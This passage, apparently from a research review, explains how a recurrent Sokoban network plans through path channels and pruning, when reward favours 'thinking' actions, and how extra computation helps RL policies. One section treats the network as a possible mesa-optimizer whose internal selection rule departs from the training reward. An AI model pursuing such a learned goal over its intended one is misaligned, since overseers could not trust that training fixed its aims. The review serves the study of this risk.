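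The following calculation uses invented weights to show the mechanism. An arrow receives 1 unit of support from a neighbouring arrow in line with it and 0.5 from one at a turn. At the fork on square 2, only the arrow with more support remains, with a strength of 1. An arrow that runs into a wall gets a strength of −1. Each tick uses the arrow strengths from the previous tick, and the image of the board keeps the first arrow at each end active.

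| Tick | Branch to the right | Branch down to the target | Support at the fork, right : down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts at the box, on 1 | starts next to the target, on 6 | 0 : 0 |
| 2 | reaches the fork, 2 | grows back to 5 | 1 : 0.5 |
| 3 | reaches 3 | grows back to 4 | 1 : 0.5 |
| 4 | hits the wall and turns negative there | reaches the fork but loses | 2 : 1.5 |
| 5 | negative value cancels the arrow on 3 | remains active on 4, 5 and 6 | 2 : 1.5 |
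| 6 | loses at the fork | wins and joins the box's route | 1 : 1.5 |

At tick 4, the rightward arrow at the fork has support from squares 1 and 3. The downward arrow has support from square 4 and a weaker contribution from the turn, so it loses. Once the wall has cancelled the arrow on square 3, only one neighbour still supports the rightward arrow. The downward arrow still has 1.5 units of support, which is now enough to win, and the map contains a complete route: right, then down four times.

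Taufeeque and colleagues traced a larger case of this kind on a 20-by-20 board. A route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative activity then travelled back along the route until the network switched to the other branch at the junction. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and drew its route through the wall.

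### How much of the mechanism is established

Humans labelled the channels by inspection, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next. They erased what a channel had carried over and recomputed its values from a single observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, since doing the same to a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

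They also edited channels to make the network choose a different move, and measured success over 10,000 moves. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly better than 82.5% for earlier probes. Editing the player's channels worked 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the probes. The player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. Editing the channels for the next move worked about 99% of the time, but these are so close to the output that this is weak evidence of planning.

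To test pruning, they searched 512 levels for moments when part of a route lost more than half its activity just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions and from rules for avoiding traps, which helps explain the lower figure. Pruning is therefore only one of several reasons why a route fades.

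To test the competition, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. The network normally settled on one within a couple of steps. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and kernels. An automatic labelling method found 21 to 28 box channels in each. Most showed the clear pattern of mutual suppression. In the main network, this pattern had formed after about 19 million steps, which is less than 1% of training and well before the benefit from waiting levelled off.

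The description is still incomplete. The tidy extension patterns are averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels are shifted or have an extra square or two. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain what makes the network switch from one box to another. Moving the player one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changed the chosen route for no apparent reason.

### Does it simulate?

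A full simulator of Sokoban would take a board and an action and produce the next board. The extension kernels contain part of this knowledge, namely that a box pushed right moves one square right and that walls stop it, so Taufeeque and colleagues claim only "some components of a transition model". The network learned this part through model-free training, which had no objective for predicting anything about the board.

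The network simulates in the limited sense that activity moves across its map as a box would move across the board. There is no evidence that it produces a series of future boards, with every box and the player in their new positions. All the routes lie on one map, and time is represented mainly by the rough division between short-term and long-term channels. Similarly, Bush's blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes the memory as an implicit model that does not capture the game's full dynamics but is sufficient for planning.

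The DRC therefore partly resembles the hypothetical network that spreads a signal from each target. Its kernels also spread signals through local rules, but these signals have directions, start from boxes as well as targets, and settle into routes that predict and control later pushes. The process is closer to drawing possible routes on a map than to simulating moves.

This kind of simulation suits problems in which each box needs a path and the paths rarely interfere. It is less clear how it could handle a level where one box must move aside temporarily to let another through, because the right route then depends on where the boxes will be after earlier moves. The long-term channels help when two routes cross, but nobody has shown how the network finds such an order of moves.

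### Does it backtrack?

A program that backtracks through a search tree follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, returns to the last point where it had a choice, restores the board as it was there, and tries the next option. It records which options remain, so in a finite tree it eventually tries them all.

The DRC gets a similar result in a different way. It works from the present board throughout, so it has no earlier board to restore. It can also start building an alternative before it abandons the first route. In the worked example, the branch from the target kept growing while the other branch led at the fork, and pruning then removed that other branch. Because the same kernels operate everywhere at once, the network can prune a route in one corner while extending another elsewhere.

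*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier experiment at the research organisation FAR AI, shows a purer form of parallel pruning. Its network starts from the dead ends of a maze and fills inwards. At each junction, it continues filling if every branch that has arrived there is a dead end. It never has to commit to a wrong path and then abandon it. The Sokoban network does form a tentative route and later withdraw it, so "backtracking" fits it better than it fits the maze network.

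Taufeeque and colleagues found no list of failed branches, and nothing in the mechanism they describe guarantees that the network will eventually try every option. When they made the kernels stronger to help with large boards, the plan sometimes went into a loop that the network could not back out of. A tree search that keeps track of where it has been would not fail in this way.

These results also bear on the earlier conclusion by Taufeeque and colleagues that the network probably doesn't search, because they had found no competing plans with values attached. The path channels do contain competing pieces of route, and their activity determines which piece remains. But the channels don't contain a set of complete plans, each with its own predicted outcome.

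### What convolution contributes

The extension kernels work on every square because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. If the network learns in the top left corner of a level that pushing right moves a box one square right, the same rule applies in the bottom right without separate training.

One set of three-by-three kernels connecting 32 channels to 32 channels, shared across every square, has 9 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights. A layer that connected every value on a 10-by-10 board to every other would need 3,200 × 3,200, or about 10 million, and would have to learn the effect of a push separately for each square. The plain LSTM in the comparison by Guez and colleagues, which did not share weights this way, solved fewer levels and gained nothing from extra time.

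So the designers built in the network's ability to reuse a step in a new place, and the network did not have to learn it from reward. Reward shaped the rule itself: which channels stand for which directions, which way each one spreads, and how walls and competing routes suppress it. This bears on the wider doubt about whether reward can teach steps that recombine, because a new arrangement of walls often requires only familiar pushes in new places.

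A convolution treats all positions alike but not all directions, so the network had to learn each direction separately, and it did so unevenly. Taufeeque and colleagues count three box channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. In the level with two equally good routes, the network favoured down over right only because the weights for down were stronger.

The sharing also lets most of the network run on boards of any size. Bush's *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes a DRC trained on mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. Given enough ticks, its internal routes could extend through mazes of 199 by 199. But the last layers have separate weights for each position and fit only the original board, so on larger Sokoban boards Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with a small readout that matched their choice of move 77.9% of the time.

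A rule that applies everywhere on the board may still be too weak to extend a route very far. On a 40-by-40 board, the original network's routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed the level. Training on small boards had made the kernels only as strong as small boards required. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by a constant, the network solved the level without further training. They give the constant as 1.4 in the main text, but in the appendix they report that 1.2 was sufficient and show a run at 1.4 getting stuck in a loop. On a family of zigzag levels, a factor of 1.2 raised the largest solvable board from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25, but the routes faded again on larger boards.

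Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from what the kernels do that this simple change would work, so its success is good evidence for the proposed mechanism. The result also shows that the network had learned a reusable step but had not learned to repeat it reliably over arbitrary distances.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that pursues a goal by internal search. The concept matters in AI safety because training rewards behaviour and does not directly choose the internal goal. A network could perform well in training while pursuing a goal slightly different from the intended one, and the difference might show only later.

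Taufeeque and colleagues presented the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer when they released it in 2024, but said it was unclear whether it would behave as a utility maximizer, meaning an agent that consistently chooses whatever scores highest on one measure. In the later paper, they make the stronger claim that the network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and they say they can point to both its planning process and its learned value function.

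"Value function" here means the strength of activity in the path channels, not the network's ordinary value output. Targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity, and the extension kernels spread both along a route. The competition at each square then favours the stronger direction. Because this activity ranks actions in a given situation, it is close to what reinforcement learning calls a Q-function, an estimate of the return from taking a particular action.

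This internal value differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points per step, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the path channels do not seem to record length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route to the same target. They set the network's starting activity so that both routes were two squares from completion, and the network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short route had two, it chose the short one. The network normally takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

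The experiment supports the claim that the network has its own selection rule, which agrees with the reward in ordinary levels but departs from it in an artificial one. Calling that rule a goal is more debatable, because the activity that supposedly measures a route's value also represents the route, and the preference for down over right is an arbitrary result of the learned weights. If an optimizer must represent its goal separately from its plans, nobody has found such a goal in this network.

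The range of possible goals is also narrow. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers it of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network is more flexible, since it revises routes and divides targets among boxes, but its known mechanism only connects boxes to targets. If the network also pursues the larger goal of finishing the level, the order in which it moves the boxes should show this most clearly, but Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain that order.

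## When does reward favour thinking before acting?

The Sokoban network works out its routes during the three ticks it runs before each move, which use up no steps in the environment. It is harder to see why reward would favour thinking when an agent must give up a step to do it, since the thought earns no reward, moves no box and delays every later reward. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked when model-free training would still favour such a step. Their answer depends on what the agent can already do before it learns to think.

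### The thought MDP

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ of a reinforcement learning problem, together with the rule for which state follows each action. Hanna and Corrado add a set of *thought states*, a set of thought actions, and a rule for which thought state follows each thought action, and call the result a *thought MDP*.

The agent is now in an environment state s and a thought state τ at the same time. Its policy takes both into account and picks one action per step:

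- an ordinary action a changes s, earns the reward r(s, a) and leaves τ as it was;
- a thought action c changes τ, earns nothing and leaves s as it was.

The policy depends on τ, so the agent may behave differently in each thought state. Each of these ways of behaving is a *sub-policy*. For example, a Sokoban player might push the nearest box in one thought state and clear the doorway first in another, and a thought action would switch between the two. In this model, a thought need not contain a plan or predict a consequence, so "thinking" is broader than decision-time planning.

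Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action leads deterministically to one thought state, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state. They also assume that the environment waits while the agent thinks, and they discount a thought step by the same amount as a move.

### Why the best policy never thinks

Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never takes a thought action. To see why, suppose that one did. In state s it takes k thoughts, which bring it from thought state τ₀ to τₖ, and then it acts. The thoughts earn nothing, so the value at the start is

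v(s, τ₀) = γᵏ v(s, τₖ)

The thought state does not affect how the environment responds to moves. Another policy could therefore start in τ₀ and immediately make the moves that the first policy makes from τₖ. It would earn v(s, τₖ), which is more than γᵏ v(s, τₖ) because γ is below 1 and the value is positive. So the first policy was not optimal. Thinking forever earns nothing, so it is not optimal either.

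The proof requires a discount factor γ below 1, but Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that developers commonly set γ to 1 when they train language models with reward. Delaying the reward by thinking then doesn't reduce the return, so a policy that thinks can earn the same return as one that doesn't.

### How learning can still select a thought

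The proof describes the end of learning. To study what happens on the way there, Hanna and Corrado use *policy iteration*, an idealised procedure that most model-free methods approximate. It first works out the value of the current policy in every state. Then it switches each state to whichever action looks best, assuming that the agent will follow the old policy afterwards. The two kinds of action have these values:

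ordinary action: r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′, τ)]

thought action: γ v(s, τ′)

Here s′ is the next environment state, τ′ is the next thought state and E is an average over the possible outcomes. The update selects a thought only if γ v(s, τ′) is higher than the value of every ordinary action. One of those ordinary actions is the one the old policy would have taken, which is worth v(s, τ). It follows that

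v(s, τ) < γ v(s, τ′) < v(s, τ′)

The agent must therefore already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one. The thought gives it access to a better sub-policy, but that sub-policy must already exist when the update happens, so Hanna and Corrado conclude that the initial policy is decisive.

With γ at 0.9, a thought must lead to a sub-policy that raises the value by more than 11% to make up for the delay. It must also do better than a single improved move followed by the old behaviour. Each further thought must meet the same conditions. The agent stops thinking when the next thought would gain too little to make up for the delay, so the stopping rule comes from the reward itself.

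Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions, with the goal at the right-hand end and γ = 0.9. In thought state τ₀ the agent always walks away from the goal, and in τ₁ it always walks towards it. From a position where walking right earns a reward of 1 after five discounted steps, acting directly in τ₁ is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. An agent in τ₀ that thinks first and then walks right gets 0.9⁶ = 0.531, while walking away from the goal is worth 0.

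Stepping right without thinking doesn't help at first, because the old policy would walk straight back. Its value depends on what the agent has learned to do in τ₀ one position nearer the goal:

| Behaviour one position nearer the goal | Value of stepping right | Value of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| walks away | 0 | 0.531 |
| thinks, then walks right | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| walks right directly | 0.590 | 0.531 |

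After the first update, the agent therefore chooses to think first almost everywhere, except beside the goal, where a single step right is enough. It then learns to walk directly from positions farther and farther from the goal, as each position makes the next one easier to learn. After four rounds of policy iteration, the agent walks directly when it is near the goal and still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds it no longer thinks at all, because it has learned to do in τ₀ what it could already do in τ₁.

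### Thinking as an aid to exploration

Policy iteration has exact values to work with, whereas a real agent must first come across the reward by trial and error. Suppose that from any position the agent reaches the goal with probability at least p₀ if it stays in τ₀, and at least p₁ if it is in τ₁. Let p_c be the lowest probability with which the initial policy takes the thought that switches from τ₀ to τ₁. Hanna and Corrado show that thinking makes the problem easier, in a sense explained below, if

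p_c × p₁ > p₀

For example, let p₀ be 1% and p₁ be 20%. If the agent takes the thought at least 10% of the time, the product is at least 2%, twice the chance it had without thinking. If it takes the thought only 3% of the time, the product is 0.6%, so the condition fails even though the thought leads to a much better sub-policy.

"Easier" refers to the *effective horizon*, a measure of difficulty that has predicted fairly well which tasks standard methods can learn. The proof lowers an upper bound on this measure but doesn't show that an agent will learn faster, which Hanna and Corrado tested separately.

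### Tests in a gridworld and in language models

The test environment is a five-by-five grid. The agent can move in four directions or output one of three symbols, A, B and C, which have no effect on the grid. Each symbol also names a task. Task A is to reach the lower right corner, task B is to reach the upper left corner, and task C is to complete task A and then task B.

Hanna and Corrado pretrained a small transformer to imitate an expert that switched between tasks A and B, but not task C. At each step the expert had a one-in-four chance of outputting a new symbol, and then took the shortest route for that task. The transformer's input included everything it had done in the episode, so a symbol it had just output could affect its next moves. The pretrained network walked back and forth between the two corners, changing direction at random.

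Reward training then used task C alone, with 1 point for success and nothing otherwise. Hanna and Corrado compared four agents, running each five times:

| Agent | Result on task C |
|---|---|
| pretrained, symbols allowed | learned much faster than the others |
| pretrained, symbols blocked | began to learn, but needed many more updates |
| untrained at the start, symbols allowed | did not learn |
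| untrained at the start, symbols blocked | did not learn |

The fastest agent output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left. At first, about 30% of its actions were symbols. The share fell during training and settled near 15%, which is consistent with two thoughts in a 14-step episode. The theory predicts that the agent would eventually drop these two as well, but it was still using them when training ended.

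The agent with blocked symbols learned to trigger a sub-policy with ordinary moves instead. After two or three moves down, for example, the pretrained network tended to continue to the lower right corner. Such sequences were harder to discover than a single symbol.

Before any reward training, Hanna and Corrado also forced the pretrained network to output A at the start and B at the first corner. Its success rate rose, so the network already had thought states that led to better actions. Imitation had linked each symbol to a route, and reward only had to teach the network to use the symbols in the right order. The failure of the two untrained agents is weaker evidence, because the reward was so rare that they learned nothing with or without symbols. Thinking might still help an untrained agent on a task that it could begin to learn, but this experiment doesn't test that.

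Language models show a similar pattern. Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. None got more than 7.2% of the sums right unaided, but with correct partial sums written into the prompt they got between 28.5% and 96.1% right. The partial sums left only one addition to do, so the test shows that a good thought helps a model but doesn't show that the model would find one. Reward training does seem to draw on such thoughts where they exist. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with its thinking mode switched off. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17% to 43%, while its answers nearly tripled in length and came to resemble those it gives in thinking mode.

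### Better thought states can arise during training

The theorem compares sub-policies as they are at a single update, whether or not pretraining produced them. In the corridor, the good sub-policy exists from the start, and each combination of position and thought state has its own entry in a table. A neural network uses the same parameters in every thought state, so an update that improves its behaviour in one may change its behaviour in all the others. Training might create a useful thought state or remove the difference between two. Hanna and Corrado leave open where thought states come from in domains other than language, but hypothesise that pretraining on several tasks could produce them.

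Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a network that learned, without pretraining, to choose between thinking and acting. It had 20 seconds to reach a goal in a small maze as often as possible. Each move took 400 milliseconds. Instead of moving, the network could spend 120 milliseconds on a *rollout*, in which it imagined up to eight moves and received a report of where they led. After training, about 30% of its choices were rollouts. It made more of them when it was far from the goal or had just started a new route. When the experimenters banned rollouts, or kept the same number but shuffled their timing, the network collected fewer rewards.

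The network had therefore learned when a rollout was worth the time. But its training was not strictly model-free, because it also learned to predict its next position and the location of the goal, and the programmers had built the rollout procedure. Once those predictions are reasonably accurate, a rollout gives the network useful information about its next move, and so produces the better thought state that the theorem requires. When Jensen and colleagues withheld each rollout's report from the network, extra rollouts helped much less, so most of the benefit came from the content of the rollouts.

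The rollouts were also random samples, which breaks the assumption that each thought leads to a single thought state. This matters little, because the value of a thought becomes γ E[v(s, τ′)], and a thought is still worth taking if it helps enough on average.

An agent can also learn to use thinking without learning when to think. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025) gave an agent exactly three simulated attempts at each task before its single real one. They periodically generated new tasks and kept the 10% on which the agent's score rose most between the first simulated attempt and the real one. In effect, they built the theorem's condition into the curriculum by choosing tasks where the agent behaved better after thinking.

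On a test task that combined familiar elements in a new way, the agent's real attempts improved during this phase of training while its first simulated attempts got worse. In the corridor, by contrast, direct action gradually replaced thinking. The difference makes sense because here the agent couldn't skip its simulated attempts and only the real one counted towards its score, so it had no incentive to do well without thinking.

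### When the world does not wait

If the environment changes while the agent thinks, the value of thinking becomes γ E[v(s′, τ′)], where s′ is the environment's state after the thought. In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road, a car may arrive while the frog thinks. But thinking can also be the best choice, because a frog that has to wait for a gap in the traffic loses nothing by thinking in the meantime. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks therefore no longer holds.

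Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter language model that played Frogger and Snake. The game advanced whenever the model had written a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), whether or not it had chosen a move. A model trained on games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward when the game sped up from one step every 400 tokens to one every 50. A model trained in real time lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a kind it had not.

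That second model also saw each new position while it was still reasoning, and its training began with slow games that gradually became faster. Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time in Snake. At 50 tokens per update, the model trained on games that waited for its move scored 0.02 on practised tasks. Real-time training alone raised this to 0.55, and the two additions brought it to 0.85. Across both games, the full method also beat a version that never reasoned by an average of 33% on practised tasks, so the model had not adapted to time pressure simply by ceasing to reason. It already had a language prior, so the experiment shows how a reasoning agent learns to time its thinking, not how reasoning first arises.

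Whether a thought is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. Hanna and Corrado point out that if a thought takes 1/k as long as a move, one could discount it by γ^(1/k) instead of γ. In the maze experiment, a rollout took three tenths as long as a move. With γ at 0.9, the discount for such a thought would be about 0.97, so it would have to raise the value by only 3%, instead of 11%, to be worthwhile.

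### When rewards are negative

Hanna and Corrado rule out negative rewards because an agent might otherwise think just to delay a penalty. If every move in Sokoban carried a 0.1-point penalty and thinking carried none, a player that had made a level unsolvable would do best to think until time ran out.

The Sokoban experiments do charge for every step, so they break this assumption. But the player in those experiments has no free thoughts, since a step spent waiting costs as much as any other. Suppose that a thought and a move both cost e. Taking k thoughts and then acting is worth

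−e(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏ v(s, τₖ)

This is less than v(s, τₖ) as long as v(s, τₖ) is greater than −e/(1 − γ), the value of incurring the penalty e at every step forever. With e at 0.1 and γ at 0.97, that value is about −3.3 points, and a level that the player can still finish is worth more. The earlier proof therefore still holds when thoughts and moves carry the same penalty, so putting off penalties cannot explain why the trained network paces before difficult levels.

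A smaller penalty for waiting would bring the problem back. In the version of the game where the penalty for standing still was only 0.05, waiting forever would be worth about −1.7 points, which makes it attractive in a hopeless level. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded loops that came after the network placed its last box, so their finding that the network replaced loops with standing still is unlikely to come mainly from hopeless levels.

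In language models, penalties can lengthen reasoning even without a discount. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. Its answers still grew longer. They attribute this to PPO, a common policy-gradient method, which averages its loss over all the tokens in an answer. With usual settings, a wrong answer of T tokens contributes a loss of roughly 0.5/(0.05 × T). That is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 1,000, so making a wrong answer longer reduces its loss. If reasoning grows longer during training, that is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning helps.

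### When one step is not enough

The proof that the best policy never thinks also assumes that the agent can copy any behaviour from one thought state to another. A table always allows this, but a network has to compute its choice, and one step may not allow enough computation. Suppose the best move a network can find in one pass is worth 0.4, and a second pass, starting from the results of the first, finds one worth 0.6. With γ at 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Further training cannot remove this advantage if 0.4 is the most that one pass can achieve. The same limit is the most likely reason the Sokoban network still paces after 2 billion steps of training.

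This changes what the theorem implies about pretraining. The agent still has to behave better after the thought than before it, but the thought itself may produce that improvement. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) make this reply directly in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proving that the value of extra computation depends on neither pretraining nor training on many tasks. Hanna and Corrado do consider agents with limited capacity, but the limit is on how many skills an agent can retain.

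A lack of information, like a lack of computation, can make it worthwhile to think before acting. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to choose between two or three snacks. Before deciding, the network could take "mental actions", each of which returned a noisy estimate of one snack's value and carried a small penalty. It learned from reward when to stop and which snack to consider next. It favoured snacks whose value was still uncertain, and when there were three, it soon stopped considering the worst.

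Even an optimal policy would think in this task, because the estimates contain information that the network's other inputs lack. The penalty only limits how much thinking is worthwhile. Chen and colleagues supplied the module that produces the estimates so, as in the maze experiment, the network only had to learn from reward how to select among useful computations that already existed.

### Thinking as an action and thinking as computation

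Hanna and Corrado distinguish two kinds of thinking: computation inside the policy, as in earlier work on the DRC, and actions that the policy selects, which they study. Reward affects the two differently.

A thought action has a probability, which the policy-gradient update raises or lowers just as it does for a move. The DRC network cannot skip its ticks, so they have no probability to adjust. Training instead changes what the network computes during a tick, by tracing how the network's parameters affected the moves that followed. A tick also does not delay any reward, so the agent never has to decide whether the tick is worth a delay.

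The theorem therefore doesn't apply to how the DRC learned to use its ticks. It concerns the choice between thinking and acting, and the DRC doesn't make that choice within a move. The DRC also didn't start with a good sub-policy that a thought could activate. Training built the planning procedure gradually, because better internal computation led to better moves.

The network does choose between thinking and acting from one move to the next. A loop in Sokoban works like a thought action that takes several steps, because it changes only the network's memory. By the theorem, training favours the loop only if the network already acts better with the changed memory. The planning procedure the policy has learned can provide that improvement. Reward could therefore first teach a network to compute something useful within each move, then to delay a move when the computation needs more time.

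Written reasoning in a language model combines both kinds of thinking. Each token is an action with a probability, and it becomes part of the input for every later token. Producing each new token also takes another pass through the network. A line of partial sums may help because it triggers a familiar way of doing arithmetic, stores an intermediate result, or gives the model more passes. The addition test cannot fully separate these explanations, although the model did not have to compute the partial sums because the experimenters wrote them.

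## Does more computation help a network trained from scratch?

A thought action uses up one of an agent's steps, so training on reward encourages it only if the agent acts better afterwards. Ghugare and colleagues instead gave networks extra computation before each move without letting the environment advance. They trained the networks from random parameters and measured how much they improved. They also proved two theorems about what a policy cannot do when it has too little time to compute.

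### Policies as programs with a time limit

Reinforcement learning theorists usually treat a policy as a function from states to actions and ignore how long it takes to compute. Ghugare and colleagues treat it as a program for a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The program reads the state as a string of n symbols, runs for some number of steps and outputs an action. For a given function g, the class Π_g contains the policies whose running time grows no faster than g(n).

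Every program must also be shorter than a fixed limit, K_max. Running time is therefore separate from program length, much as the number of passes through a recurrent network is separate from its number of parameters.

Their *policy hierarchy theorem* compares two time limits, g and t, where g grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), such as g(n) = n² and t(n) = n³. According to the theorem, there is a task whose optimal policy runs in time proportional to t(n), while every policy in Π_g earns an arbitrarily lower return.

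The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that computers with more time can solve strictly more problems. It constructs a task in which each episode consists of one decision:

1. The state is the text of some program M, followed by a 1 and a row of zeros. The agent must answer "accept" or "reject".
2. A referee program, D, works out the correct answer. It runs M on this same string for up to t(n)/log t(n) steps. If M rejects in that time, the correct answer is "accept". Otherwise it is "reject".
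3. A correct answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns −R.

A fast policy is a program, so some states contain its text. If D has time to finish running the policy on such a state, the correct answer is the opposite of the policy's.

The zeros ensure that D has enough time to simulate M. D needs several steps to simulate one step of M, and the number depends on the length of M's text but not on the zeros. Suppose it needs 100. With the example limits, D can finish once 100n² is less than n³/log₂ n³, which requires a string longer than about 3,500 symbols. Because program length is capped, a single threshold works for every fast policy. The argument doesn't apply to D itself, because D is too slow for its simulation of itself to finish.

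D is also a short program, which Ghugare and colleagues say takes seven English sentences to describe. The optimal policy therefore needs more time than the fast policies, but not a much longer description.

### When short tasks hide the difference

The other theorem concerns generalisation. Ghugare and colleagues turn the single decision into a series of decisions. Each correct answer removes one symbol from the end of the string, and a wrong answer ends the episode with no reward. The agent earns R only when it has removed everything after the program's text, so a longer string means a longer task.

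All the training strings are shorter than the length at which the trap starts to work, so there are finitely many of them. Some fast policy can therefore answer them all correctly and match the optimal policy's return. But infinitely many longer strings contain that policy's own text, and on each of these its first answer is wrong and it earns no reward.

*On Computation and Reinforcement Learning*, the project page for this work, explains the result by saying that a policy needs a certain amount of computation to represent the correct algorithm and will learn heuristics if it has less. This plausibly describes many real networks, but it claims more than the theorem proves. The slower class of policies also contains some that solve the training tasks but fail on longer ones. These earn the same training reward as policies that generalise, so something other than reward has to make the network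 learn the general algorithm.

The theorems prove that the better policy exists, but not that gradient descent would find it or that fast policies fail often. A policy encounters its own text with probability 1/(2^(K_max+1) − 2), which is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ if programs can be 1,000 bits long. The large loss in return therefore comes from making R enormous.

The theorems are also hard to apply to a particular network. They apply to time limits that grow at different rates as the input gets longer, but running a block of layers ten times instead of once multiplies the computation by ten at every input size. Only an experiment can show whether the extra passes help on a board of fixed size.

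### The recurrent network and its rivals

For the experiments, Ghugare and colleagues built a small network around a gated recurrent block, the IRU. If o is the observation, the network computes

e = LayerNorm(W_in o)

cₖ = cₖ₋₁ + F(cₖ₋₁, e), for k = 1, …, N

output = W_out tanh(c_N)

LayerNorm rescales the encoded observation, F is the gated block, and c is the block's internal state. The output gives action probabilities or value estimates. F uses the same weights on every pass, so increasing N adds computation but no parameters. IRU-(10) makes ten passes before every action.

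Unlike the DRC, this network has no convolutions to apply the same rule to every square of the board, so it has to learn how a box in one corner resembles a box in another.

They compared the IRU with two feedforward networks. The MLP, a plain stack of a few layers, had a similar number of parameters to the IRU but did less computation. The ResNet had a similar depth to the IRU-(10) but separate weights in every layer. On the box-moving tasks, the IRU had about 500,000 parameters and the ResNet about 3 million. The ResNet also used roughly twice as much computation. Each experiment had five runs with different random seeds.

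The networks trained on three groups of tasks:

- **Boxpick** takes place on a six-by-six grid, where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. It comes from an earlier study of whether agents can join separately learned pieces of behaviour. In the "exact" version, training involves moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, and the longer test tasks involve moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In the "general" version there are four boxes. Only one or two are off their targets in training, but all four are in the test.
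- **Lights Out** is a grid of switches, each black or white. Pressing one flips it and its neighbours, and the agent must reach a target pattern. It receives −1 at every step until it does. Training uses patterns that are few presses away, and testing uses more distant ones.
- **OGBench** is a collection of simulated robot and maze tasks. Agents learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try actions for themselves. Ghugare and colleagues used five environments with 25 tasks in total.

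Repeated computation should suit a puzzle like Lights Out. The order of the presses doesn't matter, and pressing a switch twice has no effect, so the agent only has to work out which switches need an odd number of presses. Once it has chosen the presses in the top row, it can correct any square there that is still wrong only from the row below. This determines the presses in the second row, which determine those in the third, and so on. The same short rule applies at every row, but the result depends on the whole grid.

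### Success on the training tasks

When Ghugare and colleagues increased the number of passes, N, from one to ten, success on some of the harder Boxpick and robot-arm tasks rose by up to ten times. These comparisons keep the architecture and number of parameters the same, so they are the most direct evidence that extra computation is useful.

The table compares the IRU-(10) with the feedforward networks. Each cell gives the percentage of training tasks solved after a tenth of the training steps and then at the end.

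| Task | IRU-(10) | ResNet | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick exact, 4 boxes | 88.0 → 99.6 | 45.7 → 98.8 | 12.1 → 34.1 |
| Boxpick exact, 3 boxes | 88.6 → 99.7 | 77.1 → 99.7 | 28.6 → 60.5 |
| Boxpick general, 1 of 4 boxes to move | 94.0 → 95.0 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 48.6 → 73.2 |
| Boxpick general, 2 of 4 boxes to move | 95.5 → 98.9 | 69.2 → 82.5 | 21.6 → 64.3 |
| Lights Out, 4 by 5 | 30.9 → 72.3 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 3.9 → 1.6 |
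| Lights Out, 3 by 3 | 65.4 → 100.0 | 44.3 → 84.2 | 0.3 → 0.5 |

On the exact Boxpick tasks, the ResNet reached almost the same final score as the IRU but took longer, even though Ghugare and colleagues had tuned its learning rate separately.

On 4-by-5 Lights Out, the ResNet did not catch up with the IRU even with more training. It had 20 hidden layers but solved fewer than 1% of puzzles. It did at least as much computation as the IRU, so the amount of computation cannot explain the difference. Reusing the same weights probably helped the IRU, since the puzzle requires the same rule at every row and the ResNet would have to learn that rule separately in different layers.

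The MLP's failure on 3-by-3 Lights Out also shows that the theorems don't fully explain these results. A network could solve that puzzle with about 100 hidden units in two layers. The first layer would mark where the current grid differs from the target, and the second would work out which switches need an odd number of presses. The MLP had four layers of 256 units each, so it was large enough to represent a solution, but training did not find one.

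### More passes or more layers?

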